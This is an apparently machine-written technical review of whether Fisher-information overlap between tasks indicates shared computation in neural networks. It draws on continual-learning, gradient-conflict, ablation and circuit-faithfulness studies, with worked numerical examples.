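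Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used a version that needs only a gradient from the new task. They studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return robot movements. Their "Fisher energy" is gᵀF_A g / gᵀg, where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and F_A is the empirical Fisher diagonal of the pretraining tasks divided by its largest entry. It averaged 0.02 in a 7-billion-weight model, which lost 0.3 percentage points on old tasks after learning new ones in sequence, and 0.16 in a 12-million-weight network, which lost 11.4 points.

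Two networks are too few to establish a relationship, and dividing by the largest Fisher entry makes them hard to compare. A random direction scores the average entry divided by the largest, and the largest entry tends to be bigger in a bigger network. If both networks had log-normal Fisher values with s = 2, a random direction would score about eight times lower in the 7-billion-weight model, the same as the gap Hu and colleagues report. Their gradients are not random directions, so this does not show that the normalization causes the gap. Dividing by the average entry, as *MixSD* does, would remove most of this problem.

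The large model's low Fisher energy was also not enough to prevent forgetting. The same model lost 78.7 points on old tasks when Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training.

### Gradient signs and shared components

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, used the gradient signs that the Fisher information discards. They gave five Qwen and Llama models four sets of multiple-choice questions, then trained each model on the questions it had got wrong. For each question the model had answered correctly, they computed the dot product between that question's gradient and the gradient of the training questions. A negative value means training should raise the loss on that question. Among the questions with negative values, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third.

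On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B forgot 36.0% of the questions in the most negative third and 0.9% of those in the least negative third. The forgetting rate was at least three times as high in the most negative third as in the least negative third for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions, where the rates were 12.6% in the most negative third and 11.1% in the least negative third.

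The result supports the first-order formula, but the size of a dot product also grows with the length of the gradient. A question that the model barely answers correctly usually has a long gradient, and a small change to the weights can make the answer wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from the model's confidence rather than from conflict between the tasks. Comparing questions with equally long gradients, including those with positive dot products, would separate these two effects.

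Yang and colleagues also split the dot product into one contribution per weight. For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, 49.6% of the weights had positive contributions, which reduce the loss on the old questions, and 50.4% had negative ones. The positive contributions added up to 710 and the negative ones to −1,242. A Fisher diagonal counts a weight as shared whatever the sign of its contribution. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training only the weights with positive contributions cut forgetting from 193 questions to none and raised the number of new answers learned from 127 to 189. That version of the method used gradients from the same questions that later measured forgetting, so it shows what happens when all the old data is available.

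Studies of shared components are less consistent. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* found only a weak correlation between the overlap in important parameters and forgetting, while *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found a positive one. The latter also ran the test it proposes, freezing the shared components during training on the first task. Performance on the second task improved in every combination of model and task pair, by 2.05% to 84.34% compared with full fine-tuning. Freezing any large set of components limits how much a model can change, so the fair comparison is with freezing the same number of randomly chosen components.

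### Output change on the new task

Another predictor uses only the new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on that task and compared it with forgetting. In a small image network, training steps that changed the outputs more on the new task also tended to align more with the direction that raises the old task's loss.

For a small weight update d, the KL divergence on the new task B is about ½ dᵀF_B d, where F_B is the true Fisher of B, while forgetting on the old task A depends on ½ dᵀF_A d. The two rise together when the update moves along directions that both tasks are sensitive to, so the divergence should predict forgetting in that case. If a method changes the new task's outputs through weights that the old task ignores, a large divergence comes with little forgetting.

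*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the predictor on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Larger divergence went with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction-following when the models trained on the KUP dataset, but the correlation was often negative when they trained on the biomedical dataset BioASQ. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so the negative ones could be noise. However, a predictor that contains no information about the old task cannot distinguish cases where larger divergence goes with more forgetting from cases where it goes with less.

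## How overlap and shared mechanism can come apart

Kirkpatrick and colleagues take a large Fisher overlap to mean that the network uses the same weights for both tasks, and in the same sentence they gloss this as "sharing of representations". Getting from the score to a claim about computation takes three premises:

1. The score is high because of something particular to these two tasks, not because of weights that every task is sensitive to.
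2. A weight has a high Fisher value on a task if the network relies on it for that task, and a low one if it doesn't.
3. If the network relies on the same weights for two tasks, it does the same computation for both.

All three can fail even when the Fisher values are exact and the score is well above chance.

### The same weights with opposite targets

One weight is enough to break the link between shared weights and shared computation. Let the network's output be w times the input, let the input always be 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(w − t)², where t is the target. For this loss the Fisher value is the squared input, which is 1 whatever the target. Any two targets therefore give an overlap of 1. (With a single weight the score could not be anything else, but adding a second weight whose input is always 0 gives both tasks the diagonal (1, 0), and the overlap is still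 1.)

Train the network on task A until w = 1, then on task B.

| Target of A | Target of B | Fisher overlap | A's loss before learning B | A's loss after learning B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, no value of w solves both tasks. The full Fisher matrix separated the two tasks in the rotated-weights example, but it doesn't separate these two. It is built from products of a gradient with itself, and reversing the gradient leaves those products unchanged.

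The remedy is to compare the gradients with their signs. At w = 0, the gradient of A's loss is −1. B's gradient is −1 if the targets agree and +1 if they are opposite, so the cosine between the two is 1 or −1. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative. They don't regard conflict as harmful by itself, because a network that trains on both tasks at once can still follow the average gradient. They expect harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. Their method removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

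g_A ← g_A − (g_A·g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

If g_A = (1, 1) and g_B = (−2, 1), the corrected g_A is (0.6, 1.2), which is orthogonal to g_B. In the one-weight network with opposite targets, the correction removes the whole gradient, so the weight never moves.

A more direct test is to take a training step on one task and measure the change in the other task's loss. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) defines the affinity of two tasks as one minus the ratio of the second task's loss after the step to its loss before. If training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, one step on A lowers the loss of a task with the same target from 0.5 to 0.405, an affinity of 0.19. The same step raises the loss of a task with the opposite target from 0.5 to 0.605, an affinity of −0.21.

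Both measures depend on the network's current weights. At w = 3, the gradients for targets +1 and −1 are 2 and 4. Gradient descent would lower the weight for both tasks, so the cosine is 1 even though the targets are opposite. At w = 1, A's gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined. It makes sense to compare gradient signs at the start of training and at a few later checkpoints.

A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients does not prove that the tasks use different mechanisms. Suppose one task is to answer "yes" if a review is positive and the other is to answer "yes" if it is negative. The network could judge the review the same way for both tasks and process them differently only in the last step, yet the gradients at the output would conflict.

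In language models, the evidence on whether different tasks' gradients agree in sign is mixed. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) counted, for each parameter, how many tasks had a positive gradient and how many a negative one. Most parameters that were active on several tasks had gradients of the same sign on all of them, which the paper takes as support for its view that tasks reuse basic abilities. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that some old questions had gradients that conflicted with those of the new training questions, and that forgetting was concentrated in the old questions with the strongest conflict. The first study compares whole tasks, parameter by parameter, while the second compares single questions, using the gradient over all weights. Signs could also agree without shared abilities, because if every training set rewards short answers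 in one format, every task will push some weights the same way.

### Weights that every task needs

Two unrelated tasks can have high overlap because they share the network's general-purpose weights. Any two tasks in English use the same rows of the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, for common words. A normalisation weight rescales an activation at every position, whatever the text is about.

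The output layer shows most clearly that tasks can overlap without sharing a mechanism. Its weight from feature j to token k has a Fisher value equal to the mean of p(1 − p)h², where p is the probability of token k and h is the value of the feature. On a chemistry quiz and a law quiz that both have answers A to D, nearly all the probability goes to the same four tokens, so only four rows of the layer have Fisher values much above zero. If the model is guessing on both quizzes, p(1 − p) is 0.1875 in each of those rows. If the Fisher values are also spread evenly within the rows, the overlap in this layer is 1, while shuffling them in a layer with 128,256 tokens gives an overlap of about 0.00003. The score is therefore some 32,000 times its chance level, even though the quizzes share only their answer format.

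Format matters in other measures too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) removed the parts of a model that encode a fact for one task and checked the damage to other tasks. Task format was a dominant predictor of the damage, and tasks where the model distinguishes between answers were more entangled than tasks where it generates one.

Similar difficulty can also make tasks look alike, at least with Task2Vec's noise-based estimator, which adds the same prior to every entry of an embedding. Suppose two tasks have Fisher values (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), so that no weight matters to both, and the estimator's constants make each entry equal the Fisher value times the number of examples, plus 1. With ten examples each, the embeddings are (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and their Task2Vec similarity is 0.995. With a thousand examples each, the embeddings are (11, 1) and (1, 11), and the similarity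 falls to 0.18. Two easy tasks, or two small ones, will therefore seem related even if they rely on different weights.

In a real model, overlap common to all tasks can make up most of the overlap score between two tasks, though how much depends on the unit of comparison. *Less is MoE* (2026) trims language models for particular domains, keeping the intermediate dimensions that matter most to each of eight benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks shared at least 53.6% of the dimensions kept, and the average over all 28 pairs was 59%. Two Chinese exam benchmarks shared 69.6%, two coding benchmarks 66.5%, and two mathematics benchmarks 65.3%. These related pairs therefore overlapped only about 6 to 11 points more than the average pair. Part of the remaining overlap is due to chance, since two random sets that each keep half of the dimensions share 50% on average.

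In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks it studied. Fourteen were whole feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text token as to the body of the prompt, which is not a method for solving any particular task. The paper suggests that these components are general-purpose machinery, but it does not analyse the feed-forward blocks.

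### Subtracting a background signature

Comparing a pair's score with the score of an unrelated pair gives some protection against this problem. A more precise method is to remove the common part from each signature before scoring:

1. Estimate the Fisher diagonal on a reference set, a mixture of many tasks with the same language, length and answer format as the two under study.
2. Scale the reference and each task's diagonal to sum to 1.
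3. Subtract the reference from each task's diagonal and set negative entries to zero.
4. Scale what is left to sum to 1 and compute the overlap.

For example, let the scaled diagonals be (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for task A and (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) for task B, with a reference of (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The raw overlap is 0.97. Task A exceeds the reference only on the second weight and task B only on the third, so the overlap after subtracting the reference is 0.

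Each task needs its own sample of the reference data. If both tasks use the same reference estimate and it happens to be too low for some weight, subtracting it will leave both with an excess at that weight, and this shared error will look like overlap.

Dividing by the reference is an alternative to subtracting it. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) does this to make a network forget particular training examples. It compares each weight's Fisher value on those examples with its value on all the training data, and shrinks only the weights that are disproportionately important to the examples. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a later variant that also divides each ratio by the largest one in its layer. Like the division in the Task2Vec score, a ratio cancels each weight's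 arbitrary scale but gives tiny values as much influence as large ones, so it needs a minimum size below which weights don't count.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, show how much of a measured overlap can come from neurons that are also important for ordinary queries. For each of ten datasets of harmful requests, they found the neurons most important to a model's responses. They divided the number of neurons common to all ten sets by the number in at least one set, then repeated the calculation without the neurons that were also important for ordinary, harmless queries. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ratio dropped from 0.62 to 0.16, which means that at least 88% of the neurons common to all ten sets were removed. With a different method that scores individual weights, the ratio fell from 0.29 to 0.18, so at least 46% of the common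 weights were removed. Neither method uses Fisher values, but the same subtraction can be applied to Fisher values.

If the reference tasks also use the mechanism that A and B share, subtraction removes it along with the embeddings and the output layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises the possibility that models build general routines, such as retrieving an item from the context, and apply them to many tasks. A low score after subtraction therefore means only that A and B share little beyond what the reference tasks share with them.

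### Confident outputs

The one-weight logistic network showed that a weight's Fisher value falls as the network becomes more confident, so a weight the network relies on can have a Fisher value near zero. With weight 10 and input 1, where the right answer is "yes", the Fisher value is 0.000045. Setting the weight to zero still raises the loss from almost 0 to 0.69, the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half.

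This matters for overlap because the scaling step hands the missing share to whatever the network is unsure about. Suppose that 99% of the inputs to task A activate only this weight. The other 1% activate only a second weight, which is 0, and have labels that are "yes" or "no" at random. Task B is the same, except that its unanswerable inputs activate a third weight. The Fisher diagonals are

F_A = (0.000045, 0.0025, 0) and F_B = (0.000045, 0, 0.0025)

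and the overlap is 0.018. Yet both tasks get every answerable question right through the same weight, and deleting it ruins both. Deleting either of the other two weights changes nothing, since they are already zero. A shared mechanism can therefore go with an overlap near 0, just as opposite targets can go with an overlap of 1.

Other scores that use gradients at a single point have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which moving an input from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.993, although the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. *AtP* (2024) reports similar false negatives in language models, where a gradient can be tiny because attention has saturated or because effects along different paths cancel.

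In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked for the connections that make verbs agree with their subjects in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They tested each candidate set by disrupting every connection outside it. Sets chosen from gradients at a single point failed the test completely until they held 1,000 connections. The other methods they tried avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward block, which is essential.

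Hanna and colleagues address this by averaging the gradient over several points between the real input and an altered one. For the logistic weight, averaging the gradient at w = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and multiplying by 10 gives an estimated deletion effect of 0.28. The gradient at w = 10 alone gives 0.00045, and the true effect is 0.69. Five points, the number they use, are still too few here because nearly all the change happens close to w = 0.

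*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* changes how each weight's importance is scored. It negates the network's output scores before converting them into probabilities, so a confident correct answer produces a large gradient instead of a tiny one. In a test that began with 50 image classes and added five more in each of ten steps, this raised final accuracy from 5.76% to 58.94% on a subset of ImageNet. The result is strong evidence that ordinary Fisher values can leave important weights unprotected. But the new score is not a Fisher value, and it doesn't predict the effect of a small change to a weight.

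### Redundant components

Deleting one weight at a time can also miss a mechanism. If the logistic network has two copies of the same input, each with a weight of 10, deleting either weight leaves a score of 10 and a loss of 0.000045, so neither seems to matter. Deleting both raises the loss to 0.69. With both weights in place, each has a Fisher value of about 0.000000002, because the second copy makes the output even more confident.

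Redundancy is common in language models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that when a researcher removes the attention score of one text position, an attention layer shifts its weight to the positions with the highest remaining scores. If those positions hold the same information as the removed one, the output barely changes, and the gradient is small for the same reason. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later layers in several models compensate, imperfectly, for the loss of individual attention heads.

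Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-known case in which GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute most to this prediction, but removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its output derivative and the effect of removing it alone. Fisher values can't distinguish the two either, because if the output doesn't respond to a head at all, every weight inside that head has a Fisher value of zero.

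Their method compares the effect of removing each head before and after the three main heads are gone. It ranked a true backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. A gradient-based version of the comparison did almost as well, at 93.8%. This suggests a similar test for Fisher values, which would estimate the diagonal before and after the removal and look for weights whose values rise. But one must already know which heads to remove. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, worse than chance.

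Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. In four language models judging whether statements are true, they gradually weakened the signal in one or two key neurons and tracked how other components responded. In 68 of 81 cases, the response was nearly linear, with no sign of a threshold. Most of these components were counterweights, which already push against the key neurons in the intact model and push less as the signal fades. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit behaved the same way.

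Truly dormant backups may be rare, and if so, many compensating components should have Fisher values above zero. But the Fisher squares the gradient, which removes the sign that would show these components oppose the answer. Two tasks can therefore be equally sensitive to a neuron that supports the right answer on one task and works against it on the other.

### What sensitivity does establish

The case for Fisher overlap rests on interference between tasks, which depends on the effects of small changes to the weights. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) argues that a task is most sensitive to changes along the leading directions of its Fisher matrix, and that similar gradients produce similar leading directions. The converse does not hold, because tasks with opposite targets can have identical leading directions but opposite gradients.

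An overlap of zero is more informative. The full-matrix overlap is 0 only if every gradient from A is orthogonal to every gradient from B. A plain gradient step on B is a combination of B's gradients, so it leaves A's output probabilities unchanged to first order, and the second-order formula ½ dᵀF_A d gives exactly zero. Any remaining interference comes from higher-order terms, which are negligible for small steps but can add up over a long run. The trace formula leads to the same conclusion for a single step.

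This guarantee doesn't cover Adam. If A's gradient is (1, 2) and B's is (2, −1), the gradients are orthogonal, but Adam's first step on B moves both weights by about the same amount, along (−1, 1). That direction is not orthogonal to A's gradient, so A's outputs change. Zero diagonal overlap is safer because the two tasks share no sensitive weights, and rescaling B's updates weight by weight can't change that.

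A high overlap score does not guarantee that two tasks share a mechanism. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* found only a weak link between overlap and forgetting. Noise in the overlap scores probably isn't the only reason, since task pairs with relatively high overlap in one model tended to have relatively high overlap in other models too.

The table lists what each conclusion about two tasks needs in addition to an overlap score.

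| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A small gradient step on B leaves A's outputs alone | None, if the full-matrix overlap is truly zero |
| Training on B will help or harm A | Gradient signs at several checkpoints, or A's loss before and after training |
| A and B are more closely related than other pairs | A background signature from similar tasks |
| A and B both depend on a group of weights | Deleting the weights, together with any backups |
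| The network solves A and B by the same computation | Changes to the computation that alter both tasks in the way the shared mechanism predicts |

Deletion alone can't establish the conclusion in the last row. Deleting the embedding table would make the model fail both a chemistry quiz and a law quiz, but that wouldn't show that it uses the same reasoning to answer them.

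## Experiments that test whether overlap means a shared mechanism

Zaman and colleagues came closest to a direct test of Fisher overlap in an appendix to *Fuse to Forget*. They planted known shortcuts in copies of BERT, then checked whether two copies had higher Fisher overlap on what both had learned than on what only one had learned.

### Planted shortcuts

They fine-tuned each copy to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and also taught it a shortcut, a rule that determines the label from special tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain. To teach the shortcut, they took a subset of the training reviews about a fifth the size of the rest, inserted the tokens and set every label by the rule. They also put a special token into a quarter of the remaining reviews, where it was unrelated to the label. They trained each copy until it labeled more than 95% of the shortcut reviews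 correctly.

Three of the rules appear in the overlap experiment:

- Single token: one marker means "negative" and another means "positive".
- Ordered pair: both markers appear, and whichever comes first sets the label.
- Token in context: one of the markers appears along with a third token, the context token, and the marker sets the label.

Zaman and colleagues then picked 200 reviews that the models had not trained on. On the unchanged reviews, both models need their shared knowledge of sentiment. To test the knowledge they don't share, the researchers made a version of the reviews for each model, reversing every label and inserting that model's shortcut tokens to match the reversed label, so that only the shortcut gives the right answer. They then estimated the empirical Fisher diagonal in each model and computed the Fisher overlap between the two models.

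| Shortcuts in the two models | Overlap on sentiment (shared) | Overlap on shortcuts (unshared) |
|---|---|---|
| Token in context, ordered pair | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Token in context, single token | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The scores are in the right order in both rows, but there are only two rows, and the unshared scores are high. Zaman and colleagues conclude that distinct sets of weights handle unshared knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with an overlap of 0.69. They give neither a shuffled baseline nor a split-half ceiling. If the Fisher values were log-normal with s = 2, overlaps of 0.69 and 0.81 would imply correlations of 0.63 and 0.79 between the two models' log Fisher values. On that assumption, the models are sensitive to largely the same weights even when they use different shortcuts. This is not very surprising, since both started from the same BERT model.

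The two columns also differ in the models' inputs. On the sentiment task both models read identical text with identical labels, while on the shortcuts they read text with different tokens inserted, which could lower the overlap by itself. Another problem is that misclassified examples dominate the empirical Fisher. Two models that started from the same BERT probably misclassify many of the same reviews, which would raise the overlap on sentiment even if they judge sentiment in different ways.

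Zaman and colleagues trained two more models that both learned the token-in-context shortcut. One also learned the ordered pair, and the other also learned a rule that combines two markers with a logical OR. Averaging the two models' weights mostly preserved the common shortcut and mostly erased the other two. Measuring Fisher overlap on this pair would have been a better comparison, because it would have compared a shared shortcut with unshared ones rather than a whole sentiment task with a shortcut. The appendix does not include this measurement.

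The second row of the table is harder to interpret than the first, because the single-token rule covers every case that the token-in-context rule covers. The single-token model gets the token-in-context reviews right without having trained on them. This pair's overlap on its shortcuts was 0.68, against 0.69 for the other pair, although one might expect it to be higher. Either the overlap score failed to detect a shared rule, or the two models reach the same answers by different computations. When Zaman and colleagues moved gradually from one model's weights to the other's, accuracy on the shortcut reviews dropped partway, which favours the second explanation. They suggest that one skill was replacing the other. Ablations inside the two models would help settle the question.

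### Noise in weights with no Fisher information

The perturbation test by Kirkpatrick and colleagues addresses a narrower question, which is whether a network can do without the weights that have low Fisher values. They took an agent trained on the Atari game Breakout and drew fresh Gaussian noise for its weights at every time step. For each noise level they recorded the score over ten full games. They compared three kinds of noise:

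- uniform noise, with the same variance for every weight
- inverse-Fisher noise, with variance 1/(Fᵢ + c) for weight i, where c is a constant
- null-space noise, restricted to changes that, according to the Fisher, leave the output exactly as it was

Whichever game the agent had learned, inverse-Fisher noise hurt less than uniform noise, but null-space noise did as much damage as inverse-Fisher noise.

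The match between those two is easier to explain than the damage. If c is small, inverse-Fisher noise falls mostly on the weights with Fisher values near zero. A weight with a Fisher value of 0 gets variance 1/c, and one with a value of 100c gets about a hundredth of that. Both kinds of noise therefore disturb mostly the same weights, and disturbing them lowers the score.

This can happen when a unit is switched off. For example, a ReLU unit with a single incoming weight of −1 and an input that is always 1 outputs 0. A small change to the weight keeps the output at 0, so the weight's Fisher value is exactly zero. But adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the weight positive 16% of the time, and the unit then sends a signal that the next layer has never received. Estimating the Fisher diagonal from too few game frames would have a similar effect, because the estimate would miss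 weights that matter only in rare situations.

The test used one game at a time, so it supports the claim that Fisher values measure a weight's importance but doesn't test whether overlap means a shared mechanism. A two-game version would add noise to the weights with high Fisher values on both games, then to the same number of weights with high values on only one, and record the scores on both games each time. The same paper already had agents that played ten games, so this experiment would have been possible.

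### Important parameters in language models

Three studies from 2026 compare the parts of a language model that matter for different tasks and then remove those parts. Only one of the studies uses Fisher values.

| Study | What it compares | How it scores importance | Overlap between tasks | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is MoE* | Feed-forward dimensions, top half for each benchmark | Empirical Fisher, averaged over the weights attached to the dimension | 53.6% to 69.6% in common | 50% |
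| Armstrong and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons, top 2% for each domain | Share of the neuron's activation that falls in the domain | Jaccard index up to 0.0029 for languages and code, 0.0162 for academic subjects | 0.01 |
| Shomali and colleagues | Weights important for mathematics but not for general language tasks | Size of the weight times the size of its input | Jaccard index above chance except in the first and last few layers | 0.005 if each ranking keeps 1% |

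*Less is MoE* has the most direct evidence on Fisher values. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small feed-forward networks and send each token to a few of them. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 4.88% of the dimensions ranked in the top half by Fisher value on all eight benchmarks, whereas eight independent random halves would share 0.39%. Removing that 4.88% cut the score on every benchmark to about 5% or below, while removing the 4.01% that ranked outside the top half on every benchmark did little harm. So the dimensions with high Fisher values on every task are ones that every task needs. Removing a random 4.88% would be a fairer comparison, because the 4.01% consists of the dimensions with the lowest Fisher values.

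A smaller removal shows that an overlap score is weak evidence about a particular pair of tasks. In the paper, removing the 12 of the model's 1.35 million dimensions with the highest Fisher values on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut GSM8K accuracy from 35.9% to 0.8%. The table shows the effect on the other benchmarks, ordered by how many important dimensions they share with GSM8K.

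| Benchmark | Dimensions in common with GSM8K | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 65.3% | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 60.9% | 30.7% | 23.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.7% | 59.3% | 53.4% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 59.3% | 32.6% | 4.3% |
| MBPP (coding) | 58.0% | 24.6% | 17.0% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 54.9% | 59.3% | 57.4% |
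| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 53.8% | 60.7% | 59.3% |

Overlap roughly predicts the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between overlap and the proportion of accuracy lost. But MMLU and HumanEval have almost the same overlap with GSM8K, and the model lost a tenth of its accuracy on MMLU and nearly nine tenths on HumanEval. The paper attributes the difference to answer length. Without the twelve dimensions, the middle layers' attention to the start-of-text token fell by about 70%. According to the paper, this attention keeps a long answer stable from one token to the next, and a multiple-choice answer barely needs it. On GSM8K, the damaged model repeated the question in 31.1% of outputs and wrote nothing in 7.5%.

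If this is right, GSM8K and MATH depend on the same dimensions, but for producing long text rather than for doing mathematics. All twelve dimensions also belong to the common core, so they are in the top half for the multiple-choice benchmarks whose scores barely dropped when these dimensions were removed. The paper cautions that removing other dimensions with unusually large activations might weaken attention in the same way.

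Armstrong and colleagues' results show that low overlap between two tasks' neurons does not guarantee that removing one task's neurons will mainly harm that task. Their sets for academic subjects were almost as separate as their sets for languages, with a Jaccard index below 0.002 for most pairs of subjects. Switching off one language's neurons did at least 37 times as much damage to that language as to the others, after subtracting the damage from switching off equally many random neurons. For subjects, the ratio was never above 2.4. They call the damage at the subject level flat, which is a little strong for a ratio of 2.4, but the contrast with languages is very large. Ranking neurons by their share of activation pushes the sets apart in either case, so a Jaccard index near zero was compatible with both highly selective damage and hardly any selectivity.

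Removal also revealed that accuracy on GSM8K depends on the code neurons, which none of the overlap scores could have shown. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons, even though the problems are in English. Switching off the English neurons changed the score by no more than 2 points in two of the three models. But in Llama 3.2 3B it lowered the score by 13.3 points, and switching off the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10.0, so the effect of the code neurons is less specific there.

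These figures are noisy. The test had only 150 problems, so an accuracy near 35% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the researchers drew only one random set per experiment. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, switching off the random set raised accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%. The drops from removing the code neurons are still too large to be explained by noise.

Shomali and colleagues compared their sets with a calculated chance level. If each ranking keeps a fraction p of the weights, and the researchers subtract the weights that also rank high for general language tasks, two random sets have an expected Jaccard index of about

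p(1 − p) / (2 − p(1 − p))

The measured overlap between languages in the middle layers was well above the level expected by chance. But the formula for chance overlap assumes that the rankings for different languages are independent. They can't be, because the score multiplies the activation by the size of the weight, which is the same in every language. Some overlap above chance would therefore appear even if mathematics in German and in Hindi had nothing in common.

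In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting the set built from the top 1% of weights cut GSM8K accuracy by more than 90% in each of the four languages, but cut reading comprehension by at most 6.4%. The researchers measured the effect of deleting each language's set only in that language. Deleting the German set and scoring English problems would have tested whether the languages share a mechanism, and deleting only the weights common to both sets would have been a better test.

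A result from Shomali and colleagues shows that the scoring rule can exaggerate the effect of deleting weights. In Qwen3 4B, deleting about 16,000 of the supposedly essential weights raised the English GSM8K score by 19.3% under a strict rule for finding the answer in the text, but by only 4.7% under a more lenient one. They inspected the outputs and found that the model had mainly become better at following the required answer format.

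### Whether one task's circuit works for another

Researchers who study circuits can test more directly whether two tasks share a mechanism by using the circuit found for one task on the other. A circuit consists of components of the network (nodes) and the connections between them (edges).

Hanna and colleagues define the test that most of this work uses. Each prompt comes with an altered version that has a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". The researchers run the network on the original prompt, but on every edge outside the circuit they substitute the activation from the altered prompt. If the circuit does the work, the answer should survive. The faithfulness score is

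faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the network's performance with the substitutions, b its normal performance on the original prompts, and b′ its performance on the altered ones. If b is 4, b′ is 0 and m is 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Researchers apply task B's circuit to task A by keeping B's list of edges and running everything else on A's prompts. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also divides the result by the faithfulness of A's own circuit, so that a poor circuit for A doesn't make the transfer look worse than it is. The paper measures this separately from edge overlap because the same connections may serve more than one function.

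The overlap between two circuits may not predict how well each one works on the other's task. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for two tasks, naming the country a capital belongs to and naming the category an object belongs to. The circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. Faithfulness was 0.61 when they applied one circuit to the other task, but 0.2 when they swapped the roles. An overlap score is symmetric, so it could not have predicted both results.

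Circuits for different versions of one task can also overlap without being interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested Qwen2.5 7B on variants of an entity-binding task. The circuits for two variants had a Jaccard index of 0.46, which is typical for that study. On one variant's prompts, its own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while the other variant's circuit had a faithfulness of only 39%.

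Tasks can also be related when their circuits overlap little. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) tested whether "formal" language tasks, which concern grammar, use different circuits from "functional" tasks, which require using language to reason or recall facts. Most pairs of circuits had low overlap, and the formal tasks overlapped no more with each other than with the functional ones. But cross-task faithfulness did separate the groups when the circuits consisted of nodes or neurons, because circuits worked better on other tasks of the same type.

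*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) finds pairs of different circuits for the same task in the same model. Across six tasks, the two circuits in a pair had an edge overlap of only 4.1% to 6.2%. Their node overlap was 49.0% to 66.9%, but each circuit contained more than half of all the nodes, so random sets of the same sizes would have overlapped by 38% to 62%. The measured node overlap was only 4 to 16 points higher than chance for each task. If a model can do one task with two nearly separate circuits, low overlap between two tasks can't show that they use different mechanisms.

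Measured overlap also depends on the unit of comparison. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that node overlap in Gemma 3 12B was well above edge overlap for every pair of tasks. Different tasks used the same components, but some of the connections between them differed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) criticizes the earlier comparisons it surveys for using only nodes and not checking how much this inflates the results. A Fisher overlap averaged over filters or whole layers is open to the same criticism.

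The most systematic ablations are in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers six tasks and five models. For each task, the paper compares the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit with the drops from removing the circuits of the five other tasks. With circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing the others, on average. With a different method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. With circuits made of individual neurons, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy far more than removing any other.

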